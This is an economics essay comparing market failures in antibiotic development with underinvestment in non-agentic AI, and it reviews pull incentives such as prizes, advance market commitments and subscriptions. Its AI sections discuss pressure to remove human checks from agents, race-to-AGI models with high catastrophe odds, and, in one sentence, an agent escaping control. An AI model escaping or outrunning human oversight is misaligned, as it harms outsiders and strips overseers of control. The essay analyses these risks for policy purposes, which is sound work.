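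Sertkaya and colleagues did this calculation for the US health department. One of their hypothetical drugs treats pneumonia that patients catch in hospital or on a ventilator.

| Stage | Years | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical research | 5.5 | $21.1 million | 35.2% |
| Phase 1 trial (safety) | 0.9 | $9.7 million | 33% |
| Phase 2 trial (early test of effect) | 1.5 | $15.6 million | 50% |
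| Phase 3 trial (large test of effect) | 3.3 | $101.4 million | 67% |
| Regulatory review | 0.8 | $2.0 million | 85% |

The company also has to pay about $140 million for a factory, a production process and further studies, though it avoids most of this if the drug fails early.

Multiplying the five chances gives 3.3 percent, so about one project in 30 reaches the market. That takes 12 years. At the 11 percent return that the authors assume investors require, a dollar received in 12 years is worth about 29 cents today. At the start of the project, a dollar of income at approval is therefore worth

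$1 × 0.033 × 0.29 ≈ $0.01.

In the published estimate, the American market for such drugs is $3.47 billion a year, and the new drug is expected to win about 18 percent of it at its peak, or $630 million a year. Twenty years of these sales would be worth roughly $2.2 billion at launch, but only about $21 million at the start of the project. Expected costs are about $26 million, including $16 million for preclinical research, which the company pays for even if the drug fails. These intermediate figures are reconstructed from the published inputs, and they imply a loss close to the published $4.5 million.

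A payment at approval would have to be about $480 million to cover a loss of $4.5 million, because only one project in 30 would receive it, and only after 12 years.

Society would gain about $12.2 billion on average from the same project, after allowing for the chance of failure. Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from a loss of $23.5 million to a gain of $126.7 million for the company, and from about $1 billion to $161 billion for society. Still, the lowest estimate for society is more than eight times the highest for the company. The figure for society assumes the drug would improve patients' outcomes, which a real new antibiotic may not do.

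The gap between the two values is therefore more certain than the company's loss. The study gives a strong launch a 60 percent chance, but its table of expected market shares appears to use 40 percent. Correcting this would reduce the loss to about $1 million. For four of the six infections studied, the average value to the company was positive, between $9 million and $37 million. The study still treats this as too little because it assumes a company wants at least $100 million before it will start, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. If companies would accept less, drugs for these four infections might not need a reward.

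Later evidence suggests the real figures are worse. Outterson, who worked on the 2014 study, now thinks that it and similar studies overestimated revenue and the success rate of early research, and underestimated costs after approval. Sertkaya and colleagues based their sales curve on Cubicin, one of the most successful antibiotics of its time. They forecast that the pneumonia drug would earn an average of about $90 million a year over its first five years. A study cited by Evans and colleagues found that antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020 had median worldwide revenue of $16 million a year.

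### Approved drugs and bankrupt companies

The best-known failure is Achaogen, a small American company. It modified an antibiotic that Bayer had discovered in 1970 to make plazomicin, a drug for complicated urinary tract infections. American regulators approved the drug in 2018. It brought in $0.8 million that year, and Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Wells and colleagues estimate that investors and government agencies lost almost $800 million, while Burnett puts the company's funding at about $500 million.

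Achaogen charged $4,955 for a course of its antibiotic. Colistin cost about $56 a day, so even ten days of it cost roughly a ninth as much. The company also had to pay for a sales operation and for further trials in children, which companies usually fund from early sales. Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, one of Achaogen's investors, said the collapse sent the message that there was "no viable route to commercial success for new antibiotics".

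Plazomicin is weaker evidence of market failure than Farrar's remark suggests. Regulators did not approve it for infections that resist carbapenems, powerful antibiotics that doctors often use when others fail. It would probably have been most valuable against those infections. Critics later said it offered limited benefits over existing treatments for urinary infections. Hospitals may have been right not to pay $4,955 for it, even if they would also have underpaid for a better drug.

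The original plan wasn't very promising either. In 2014, plazomicin was forecast to earn $66 million a year from America and Europe. Over twelve years, that would be $792 million, about the same as the higher estimate of the amount invested, before running costs or any return to investors. Wells and colleagues argue that small drug companies depend less on future sales than on persuading the next investor, or a larger company, that the drug will be worth more later. Government push funding helped Achaogen get plazomicin approved but did not create customers for it.

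Other small companies have done badly. Of 12 antibiotic companies that went public over about a decade, only five were still active when Evans and colleagues wrote. Wells and colleagues report that since 2010 every small or medium-sized company that won approval for an antibiotic has gone bankrupt or left the market on poor terms.

Some antibiotics have made a lot of money. Cubicin earned its maker, Cubist, $967 million in 2013, and Pfizer's Zyvox earned $1.1 billion in 2008. Both treated MRSA, a resistant infection that was common in hospitals, and both companies argued that their drug would save hospitals money compared with an older one. Gepotidacin, which GSK developed with $200 million from a US government agency, may also make money because it treats urinary infections and gonorrhoea and so has many potential patients, but it is too early to know.

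### The historians' challenge

Wells and colleagues don't dispute that companies lose money on new antibiotics. They argue that calling this a problem of incentives was a choice that suited the drug industry and rich countries.

The phrase "empty pipeline" has been traced to the mid-1990s, when the antibiotic business was not in crisis. Worldwide revenue grew from about $22 billion in 1998 to over $25 billion in 2009. Large companies were leaving because other drugs paid better. Roche decided not to develop a successor to its antibiotic Rocephin, even though Rocephin earned well over $1 billion a year.

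The historians also found that in 92 articles on antibiotic innovation from 1995 to 2005, 19 percent of authors worked in industry and only 1 percent came from low- and middle-income countries. Industry authors called for longer patents and easier trials. At the time, companies faced expiring patents on their best-selling drugs and public anger over the price of HIV medicines. Blaming weak incentives let them ask for help without inviting wider criticism of how they developed and priced drugs.

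Governments had other options. Around 2015, WHO officials hoped to set up a global research fund. People involved recalled at a 2024 seminar that British and American officials preferred financial incentives for companies, and the fund never got onto the agenda of the G7 group of rich countries. The historians point to China as an alternative, where the government has funded drug development directly since 2008. Seventeen new Chinese antibiotics are in clinical trials, though many Chinese compounds are variations on existing ones.

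This is good evidence that interested parties helped choose the remedy. It is weaker evidence about their motives, since counting authors shows who wrote the articles but not why, and 77 percent of the authors worked at universities in rich countries. An argument can be correct even if it benefits the people making it.

Rising revenue also doesn't show that the next antibiotic would have been profitable, because most antibiotic sales are of old generics. Evans and colleagues report that worldwide revenue from antibiotics still under patent fell from $19 billion in 1999 to $8 billion in 2021. None of the historians' evidence shows that anyone pays for the insurance a new antibiotic provides or the infections it prevents, so there is still a gap between what the drug earns and what it is worth to society.

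The critique is a stronger objection to the idea that rewards are the natural solution. Investors compare antibiotics with whatever else they could fund. In 2000, a drug expected to earn $500 million a year looked worthwhile, but in 2023 two versions of one diabetes drug earned $17.8 billion. As profits elsewhere rise, the reward needed to attract a company rises too, even if antibiotics become no harder to develop. Wells and colleagues conclude that health systems cannot keep up with these rising rewards and should support a wider range of developers, including public ones.

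Public development might not have to match the profits on diabetes drugs, but it would still have to pay for the 29 projects in 30 that fail. The historians do not show that it would produce more good antibiotics for the same money. The public and private laboratories they admire from the mid-twentieth century also worked at a time when many of the easiest antibiotics had not yet been found, an advantage no funding model can bring back.

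## Why investors favour AI agents and whether that is a market failure

Non-agentic AI has plenty of potential users, unlike new antibiotics, which earn little because few patients take them. Investors still put far more money into agents. Agents may be more useful, in which case investors are right to prefer them. They may also look more profitable than they should because outsiders bear part of the risk. Both explanations are probably partly true, but only the risk to outsiders would justify a public reward for non-agentic AI.

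### Why customers pay more for agents

AI agents can save employers more in wages than tools that only assist a worker. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of reviewing the research on a subject. A person using a search engine finds and reads papers, follows up references and writes the review, whereas a person using a more agentic system names the subject and waits. If the review takes 20 hours at $50 an hour, a better search engine that saves five hours is worth $250 to the employer, while an agent that leaves only two hours of checking is worth $900.

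Chan and colleagues expected companies to adopt agents for this reason. They also thought a system free to choose its own method might find solutions people would miss. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that confused observers.

Keeping people involved also slows AI systems down. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. As AI gets faster, a company therefore saves a larger share of the time by removing people. If a task takes ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of human checking, dropping the check halves the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the task takes 10.1 minutes with the check and six seconds without it.

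Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess may exaggerate the trend, since losing a game does little harm. A hospital has more reason to keep someone who can stop a bad decision, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the adoption of agents.

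Gwern also argues that agents will understand the world better because they can choose what to learn from. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. An agent could similarly run the experiments it would learn most from, while a predictor can learn only from the data it is given. In principle the agent can't do worse than the predictor, since it can always choose to only answer the question.

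This claim about understanding is weaker than the claims about wages and speed. An agent matches a predictor only once it has learned when acting doesn't help, and learning that takes data and training. Language models also get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed text, before anyone trains them to act. Many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which part of an image to examine closely, happen inside a computation. A system can make those choices without having goals about the world, so LawZero's goal-free design could make them too, though it would still have to wait for people to run its experiments.

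### What agents earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, giving an unusually detailed view of the business. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports revenue of $16.95 billion for the third quarter alone.

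None of these figures separates agents from other products. Usage fees made up 80 percent of first-half revenue. Agents probably account for much of that, because an agent that works for hours uses much more computing than a person asking a few questions. But a company that uses Claude just to sort a million documents also pays by use.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest cause of the company's growth. Business users who don't write code bring in much less, under $75 a month each on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Some of those users also run agents, so the contrast is only suggestive.

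Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue in May at more than $47 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, though the two companies may calculate the figure differently.

High revenue has not yet brought Anthropic steady profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the loss at $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

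Investors are therefore paying for expected growth. They have put $141 billion into Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing. Much of the expected growth depends on agents. Franzen describes a plan for Claude to go beyond answering questions and writing code, with millions of copies working independently on assignments that last for weeks. If customers turn out not to want this, investors will have overestimated agents, and some of the funding gap should close without intervention.

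### What non-agentic AI receives

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to develop its new form of AI. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue averaged US$184 million a day in the third quarter.

That comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's customers are buying a finished service and LawZero is still doing research. Comparing the money each has raised is fairer, but even if LawZero receives the full amount from both governments, Anthropic has raised more than 500 times as much. LawZero is also a nonprofit, so it can't offer investors a share of future profits. Its small budget is evidence that few donors or governments have funded this approach, but not that investors examined a commercial version and turned it down.

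Investors do fund some AI built to predict. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced $600 million of outside investment in March 2025, about 20 times LawZero's starting budget. Its best-known models are non-agentic. They predict how molecules fit together, and chemists use the predictions to design drugs that the company can patent and sell.

Other companies that apply AI to science are closer to building agents. Periodic Labs launched in September 2025 with $300 million, and Lila Sciences had raised about $550 million by that October. Both want AI to propose experiments, run them in automated laboratories and learn from the results. Their product is scientific knowledge, but a system that repeats this loop with little human direction is an agent. Their investors expect, as Gwern does, that AI will learn more by acting.

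The strongest evidence against the underfunding claim is that agents are good at explaining things. Many of the scientific and mathematical results of 2026 came from agents or general-purpose models. A customer who wants to understand something can often buy an agent and ask it. This may be safe enough for mathematics, since a computer can check a proof no matter what produced it. It is less safe for a forecast about a new drug or an assessment of another AI, because the customer has to trust the answer before anyone can check it.

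Markets therefore do fund some AI built for understanding, but the evidence suggests that very little private money goes into general-purpose AI designed to have no goals.

### When choosing the agent is a market failure

Suppose the freight company with late deliveries could buy either an agent worth $500,000 a year to it or an explaining system worth $100,000 a year, and both cost the same to supply. The company would buy the agent. If the agent also imposes an expected $50,000 a year of harm on outsiders, it is still much better for society than the explaining system. If the expected harm is $450,000 a year, the company would still buy the agent, even though it is worth only $50,000 a year to society, half as much as the explaining system.

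With equal costs, choosing the agent is a market failure only if

harm to outsiders > value of the agent to its buyer − value of the alternative to its buyer.

The left-hand side also includes any unpaid benefit of the alternative. The right-hand side is already large, judging by what customers pay, and Amdahl's law suggests that it will grow. Someone who thinks agents cause modest harm should therefore conclude that the market is mostly choosing well. Steering investment is justified only if the expected harm is very large.

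Society can have agents and still benefit from a goal-free predictor, for instance as a guardrail, so the predictor could be underfunded no matter how useful agents are. But most of its safety benefit would still depend on it replacing some agents or blocking some of their worst actions.

### Harm that agent companies don't pay for

Anthropic's own filing gives reasons to doubt that the companies that make and use agents will pay for all the harm those agents cause. According to Franzen, the company warns that nobody knows when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, or whether courts will enforce contracts that limit liability. The company adds that agents may work too fast for people to check what they do, and that a severe enough incident could do more damage than the insurance industry can cover.

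Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, but better evidence of who would bear the losses. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, and outsiders bear at least $90 billion. Even perfect courts couldn't make the company pay for harm beyond its worth after the event.

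In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much avoiding a catastrophe would be worth. He reasons that because American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of economic output per person. He notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of its output to fight a COVID-19 mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

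At that value, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the cost of the Canadian and German funding, which comes to about 60 cents per American. Counting only American lives, it would be enough to lower each American's risk of death by one in 16 million.

This makes a large unpaid benefit plausible, but it is a poor argument for non-agentic AI in particular. Nobody can measure a reduction in risk of one in 16 million, and supporters of almost any safety project, such as better tests for agents or tighter security at AI companies, could claim to achieve it just as easily. Jones's figures support spending more on reducing the risk, but LawZero's approach would have to compete for that money with everything else that might reduce it.

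### Safety that customers partly pay for

Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider can first pay for additional safety training, which helps every agency, and then bargains with each agency over fees. Each agency can then pay for further training that helps only itself, before the agencies compete for travellers.

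The provider gains from a safer model only because the agencies are willing to pay more for access, and bargaining leaves it with only part of that increase. Suppose that *n* units of safety training cost the provider *n* dollars and are worth 20√*n* dollars to all the agencies together. A provider that kept the whole benefit would do 100 units, because beyond that point each additional dollar of training brings in less than a dollar. If it keeps only half the benefit, it stops at 25 units.

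That example matches a case in Tsoy's model. When the agencies pay by subscription and also do some training of their own, the provider does

φ^(1/(1−ρ))

times as much safety training as would be best for the industry. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the agencies' tasks. With both at one half, the provider does a quarter of the ideal amount. The agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but they bargain one at a time.

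Competition between the agencies, by contrast, generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. A company selling an unusually honest predictor might therefore do well, since its customers would have fewer mistakes to pay for.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, which limits how well it applies to LawZero's case. Toxic replies and bad advice hurt the firm that bought the chatbot, so the firm has a reason to pay for one that produces fewer of them. If an agent escaped control, most of the victims would be people who had never bought it, so buyers have less reason to pay to prevent that harm.

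### Racing for the lead

Companies may build dangerous agents too fast because they are competing to be first, as well as because they aren't paid for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

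Surprisingly, they also find that firms may race even when they expect success to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Three firms race for a prize of $30 billion, with a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $50 billion. Even the winner loses $2 billion on average. A firm with a one-in-three chance of winning expects to lose $14 billion. If it drops out, the other two keep going and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 37 percent, so the firm would expect to lose $18.5 billion. Each firm therefore stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

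Anthropic's filing fits this picture fairly well. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its own research, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A company that simply wanted to grow might say the same, so the filing is weak evidence about motives, but it does show that Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down on its own.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the contest for leadership from the harm each lab does to the others. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but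 arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces this hazard by more than the lab loses by waiting. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, waiting would cost the labs only the usual price of receiving money later, which Gan puts at *r* = 0.25 percent a month. For a lab that is racing, the required reduction is

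*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, here three. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires three times the reduction needed under a common rule, or 0.75 percent. The remaining term, for the contest between labs, adds another 7.5 percent. It depends on how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds (κ, here 7.5 percent) and on the prize's share of the industry's total value (π, here one half). A racing lab will therefore wait a month only if doing so reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

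| In Gan's main scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs finish in 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs are first made to count all their hazard, removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because when labs ignore two thirds of the hazard, every reason to hurry, including the prize, becomes three times as strong. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap.

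Gan calls these numbers illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting value of 25 percent instead, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research, which largely builds the contest's importance into the assumptions.

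In Gan's model, the assumed race doesn't occur if the starting risk is below about 12 percent, however strong the contest is. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the comparison isn't exact because the surveys, unlike Gan, don't assume a race at full speed. Still, the model's argument is strongest for people who are already very worried.

The common rule isn't necessarily what society would choose either, because it maximises the labs' joint profit. It leaves out both the public's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits of getting better AI sooner. The model's result that labs race faster than is good for them is more persuasive because it holds even without counting the harm to the rest of the world.

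### Whether a reward would reach the cause

In these models, firms choose how fast to go or how much to spend on safety, but not which kind of system to build, and none of the models includes non-agentic AI. Applying the results to LawZero therefore assumes that building a goal-free predictor is something like making a safer, slower choice. That inference seems reasonable, but the models don't test it.

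On that reading, the benefit that developers aren't paid for is only part of the cause. A reward could pay a developer for safety that customers don't buy, but it wouldn't remove the prize for leading the market with agents. In Gan's calculation, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57, which is about 27 percent of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. A new developer of non-agentic AI might achieve even less, because all three labs would still be racing.

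Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed can sometimes improve the outcome as well. LawZero, with its Canadian and German support, resembles such a project, but it would have to become a serious competitor before other companies changed their plans. In the model, giving firms more resources always brings AI sooner, and it raises or lowers the risk depending on the size of the market. A reward that AI companies could spend however they liked might therefore do harm.

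Selling the predictor as a guardrail has a similar weakness. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace. But racing labs speed up because going fast has become less dangerous, so the chance falls only to 66 percent, and about a quarter of the gain is lost. A guardrail would still be worth having in this model, but it would be less valuable than its performance in tests suggests.

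Investors also hold back because LawZero's design is unproven, and they can't tell whether it would work or what it would cost. Their caution is a market failure only if early research would have large knowledge spillovers, which is likely here because LawZero publishes its theory. Grants suit that problem, and the government money for LawZero appears to work like a grant, since it pays for development.

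It is therefore plausible that private investment in general-purpose, goal-free AI is too low, but doubtful that investment in scientific predictors is. Whether there is too little investment depends heavily on how dangerous agents are. The case that a reward could fill the funding gap is weaker, since much of the gap comes from the usefulness of agents, the race to lead the market and the immaturity of non-agentic AI.

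### How the causes compare with antibiotics

New antibiotics sell poorly mainly because they are saved for emergencies, and a funder can make up for the missing sales. Customers could use non-agentic AI without any such limit, but it has to compete with AI agents, which are more profitable and whose risks fall partly on other people.

Antibiotics resemble non-agentic AI more closely in one respect: they had to compete for investment with more profitable drugs, as non-agentic AI has to compete with agents. An antibiotic that loses money needs a reward large enough to cover the loss, but a predictor might need a reward even if it made a profit, because a company could earn more by using the same people and computers to build an agent. If agents keep improving, the reward needed to attract a good research team to non-agentic AI would keep rising.

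Overuse of old antibiotics eventually creates some demand for new ones. Ordinary use of AI agents doesn't create similar demand for safer systems, though an accident caused by an agent might frighten customers into buying them.

| Cause of low investment | New antibiotics | General-purpose non-agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little use | A major cause, since doctors hold the best drugs in reserve | A minor cause, since customers can use it freely |
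| Competing products | Cheap older drugs that often work as well | Agents that can explain a problem and also do the work |
| Harm from those products | Overuse spreads resistance, which raises the need for new drugs | Accidents may hurt outsiders without raising demand for the alternative |
| Unpaid benefits | Insurance against resistance and fewer infections, with rough estimates of their value | Lower risk if it replaces agents or blocks their worst actions, with no reliable estimate |
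| How buyers pay | Hospitals often receive a fixed sum per patient and save by choosing the cheaper drug | Companies can pay whatever the product is worth to them |
| Technical difficulty | About one project in 30 succeeds, by a well-known route | Nobody has built one, and the route is uncertain |
| Proof of quality | Trials can show that a drug works, but seldom that it is better | Correct answers don't show that a system has no goals |
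| Better uses for the money | Cancer and diabetes drugs | AI agents |

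## How pull incentives work

Under every pull incentive, the developer pays for the research and loses that money if the project fails. The incentives differ in who pays a successful developer, when, and for what. They also differ in what happens when a product works but hardly anyone uses it, which is common for new antibiotics.

| Incentive | What a successful developer gets | Who pays, and when | If few people use the product |
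|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | A sum announced in advance for reaching a stated goal | The funder, once the developer reaches the goal | The developer keeps the prize |
| Advance market commitment (AMC) | A guaranteed purchase, or a top-up on the price of each unit | Donors or governments, as buyers take the product | The developer earns little |
| Delinked subscription | A fixed yearly fee for keeping the product available | The health system, every year of the contract | The fee stays the same |
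| Market entry reward | A large sum for winning approval | Governments, at approval or in instalments afterwards | The developer keeps the reward |
| Extended exclusivity | More years without competition from copies of the same drug | Buyers of that drug, who wait longer for cheap copies | The extension is worth little |
| Transferable exclusivity voucher | More time without copies of a different drug | Buyers of the other drug, when the holder uses the voucher | The voucher keeps its value |

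*Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 pull incentives already in use for antibiotics, including looser measures such as faster regulatory review.

### Telling the types apart

The research organisation Rethink Priorities defines an inducement prize as one whose terms are set in advance. A Nobel Prize instead honours work already done. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes prizes for hitting a fixed target from prizes for beating the other entrants. The $10 million Ansari XPRIZE had a fixed target and was for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course, so it didn't need to know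 in advance how fast a good vehicle should be.

Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, point out that prizes have typically produced demonstrations rather than products that people can use at scale. An advance market commitment (AMC) pays only as buyers take the product, so it also tests whether they want it. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes a version in which donors top up the price of each vaccine dose and the firm agrees to keep its own price close to the cost of production. Any firm whose product meets the specification can take part, whereas an ordinary purchase contract names its supplier.

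An AMC that pays only by the dose gives a lone supplier little reason to build a large factory. Suppose a $100 million fund pays $5 a dose, enough for 20 million doses. A supplier making four million doses a year would collect the whole fund in five years. If it made only one million a year, it would collect the same amount over 20 years, and its factory would cost much less to build. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying each firm's share of the fund to the capacity it promises. In the first AMC, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease (a cause of pneumonia and meningitis), a firm that committed to supply a tenth of the doses needed each year secured a tenth of the $1.5 billion fund.

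Subscriptions and market entry rewards both pay the developer even if sales are low. England's subscriptions pay £5 million to £20 million a year for each qualifying antibiotic. A market entry reward paid as a lump sum is simpler, but regulators often approve an antibiotic before anyone knows how well it works against resistant infections, so the funder may pay for a disappointing drug. Most versions spread the reward over several years, according to *Antibiotics—From There to Where?*, which makes it much like a subscription.

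A 2012 American law gives qualifying new antibiotics five more years of exclusivity, the period in which other companies cannot sell copies of a drug. But an extension does little for a drug that sells poorly. A transferable voucher avoids this problem by letting the company extend exclusivity on a different drug, or sell that right to another company. *Antibiotics—From There to Where?* gives the example of Humira, which brought in $14 billion a year, or about $270 million a week.

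The government pays no reward under a voucher scheme, but patients and insurers keep paying the full price of the other drug. The voucher's value also depends on that drug's sales, not on how useful the antibiotic is. A week of extra exclusivity on a drug that sells $1 billion a year would protect only about $19 million of sales.

The European Union's new medicines law includes a transferable voucher for companies that tackle antimicrobial resistance, according to El Español's *Así modifica la UE las patentes de los nuevos fármacos* (2026). The law enters into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Despite their similar name, priority review vouchers only speed up the American drug regulator's decision, from ten months to about six.

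### The smallest reward that works

A firm invests if its expected income, in today's money, is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × (*R* + *S*) > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *R* the reward, *S* the profit from sales and *c* the cost of the research. The discount factor *d* is today's value of a dollar received when the project succeeds. *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health* (Ridley, Sun and Xu, 2025) bases its model on a fuller version of this condition that also includes grants and payments after a failure.

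In an invented example, a firm has to spend $20 million now for a 25 percent chance of success in seven years. Its investors want a return of 10 percent a year, so a dollar in seven years is worth about 50 cents today. A successful product would earn $40 million from sales. Without a reward, the firm can expect only 0.25 × 0.5 × $40 million = $5 million, so it won't invest. The smallest sufficient reward is

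*R* = *c* / (*p* × *d*) − *S* = $20 million / 0.125 − $40 million = $120 million.

Each additional $1 million of cost adds $8 million to the reward. So does each $1 million the firm could have earned by putting the same people on another project.

| Change to the example | Smallest sufficient reward |
|---|---|
| No change | $120 million |
| Success takes 14 years instead of seven | $280 million |
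| Firms see a 50 percent chance that the funder will pay | $240 million |
| Three firms try independently, and those that succeed share the reward and the sales | $168 million |
| Three firms try, but they all succeed or all fail together | $440 million |

With three independent firms, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 25 to 58 percent, so the funder pays a larger reward but gets a better chance of success. But if all three depend on the same scientific assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 25 percent, while each firm still expects to share any reward with the other two. In this situation, Clancy and colleagues advise funders to pick a few truly different approaches themselves instead of offering an open prize.

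A shared reward also lets the funder set aside less money. With one shared pot, the funder needs $168 million. If it paid each successful firm separately, its average payment would be the same, but it would have to offer about $129 million apiece and keep $388 million ready in case all three succeeded. Sayed and Snyder (2026) prove a general version of this result in a preliminary draft, *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*.

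In practice the funder has to guess the firm's costs, which the firm has a reason to exaggerate. Kremer and colleagues argue that when a product would be very valuable, the funder should risk paying too much rather than too little. In one of their calculations, paying $3.50 a dose for the pneumococcal vaccine was better than paying $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that firms would refuse. That percentage depends on what else donors could do with the savings.

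### Separating payment from use

Delinkage means separating a company's income from how much of its product people use. Outterson, Gopinathan and colleagues (2016) propose it in *Delinking Investment in Antibiotic Research and Development from Sales Revenues* because a company that depends on sales has a reason to encourage overuse.

Suppose a new antibiotic has to bring in $50 million a year and sells for $5,000 a course. The company must sell 10,000 courses a year, but only 1,000 patients a year have an infection that nothing else cures. It can either lose money or persuade doctors to give the drug to 9,000 people who don't need it. If the health system instead pays a subscription of $50 million a year, the company earns enough even if it supplies only those 1,000 patients, and it gains nothing by selling more.

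This is full delinkage. Under partial delinkage, the company receives a smaller reward and keeps its income from sales. That costs the funder less, but the company still has some reason to oversell. Outterson and colleagues also warn that it may concentrate on countries that pay high prices.

Delinkage also removes sales as evidence of a drug's value, so a company could collect its fee for years on a drug that doctors have good reason to avoid. Outterson and colleagues suggest a basic payment at approval, followed by yearly payments that rise if the drug proves effective. The contract also has to cover supply, since a company with a fixed fee saves money by making less. A fixed fee doesn't ensure that patients in poor countries can get the drug, so funders would have to write access into the terms.

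Delinkage suits products that society wants to use sparingly. Donors wanted as many children as possible to receive the pneumococcal vaccine, so it made sense for them to pay by the dose instead.

### The temptation to pay less

Once a firm has done the research, the funder can save money by breaking its promise. Suppose the firm in the earlier example succeeds, and the funder wants a supply of the product that costs $10 million to make. The funder promised $120 million but now offers $15 million. The firm cannot get back the $20 million it spent on research, so it does better to accept than to walk away. A firm that expects the funder to do this will not start the research.

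Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer and colleagues say it is a particular danger for vaccines, because firms must build expensive factories before they bargain over the price. A firm may develop the vaccine but build too little capacity to serve poor countries.

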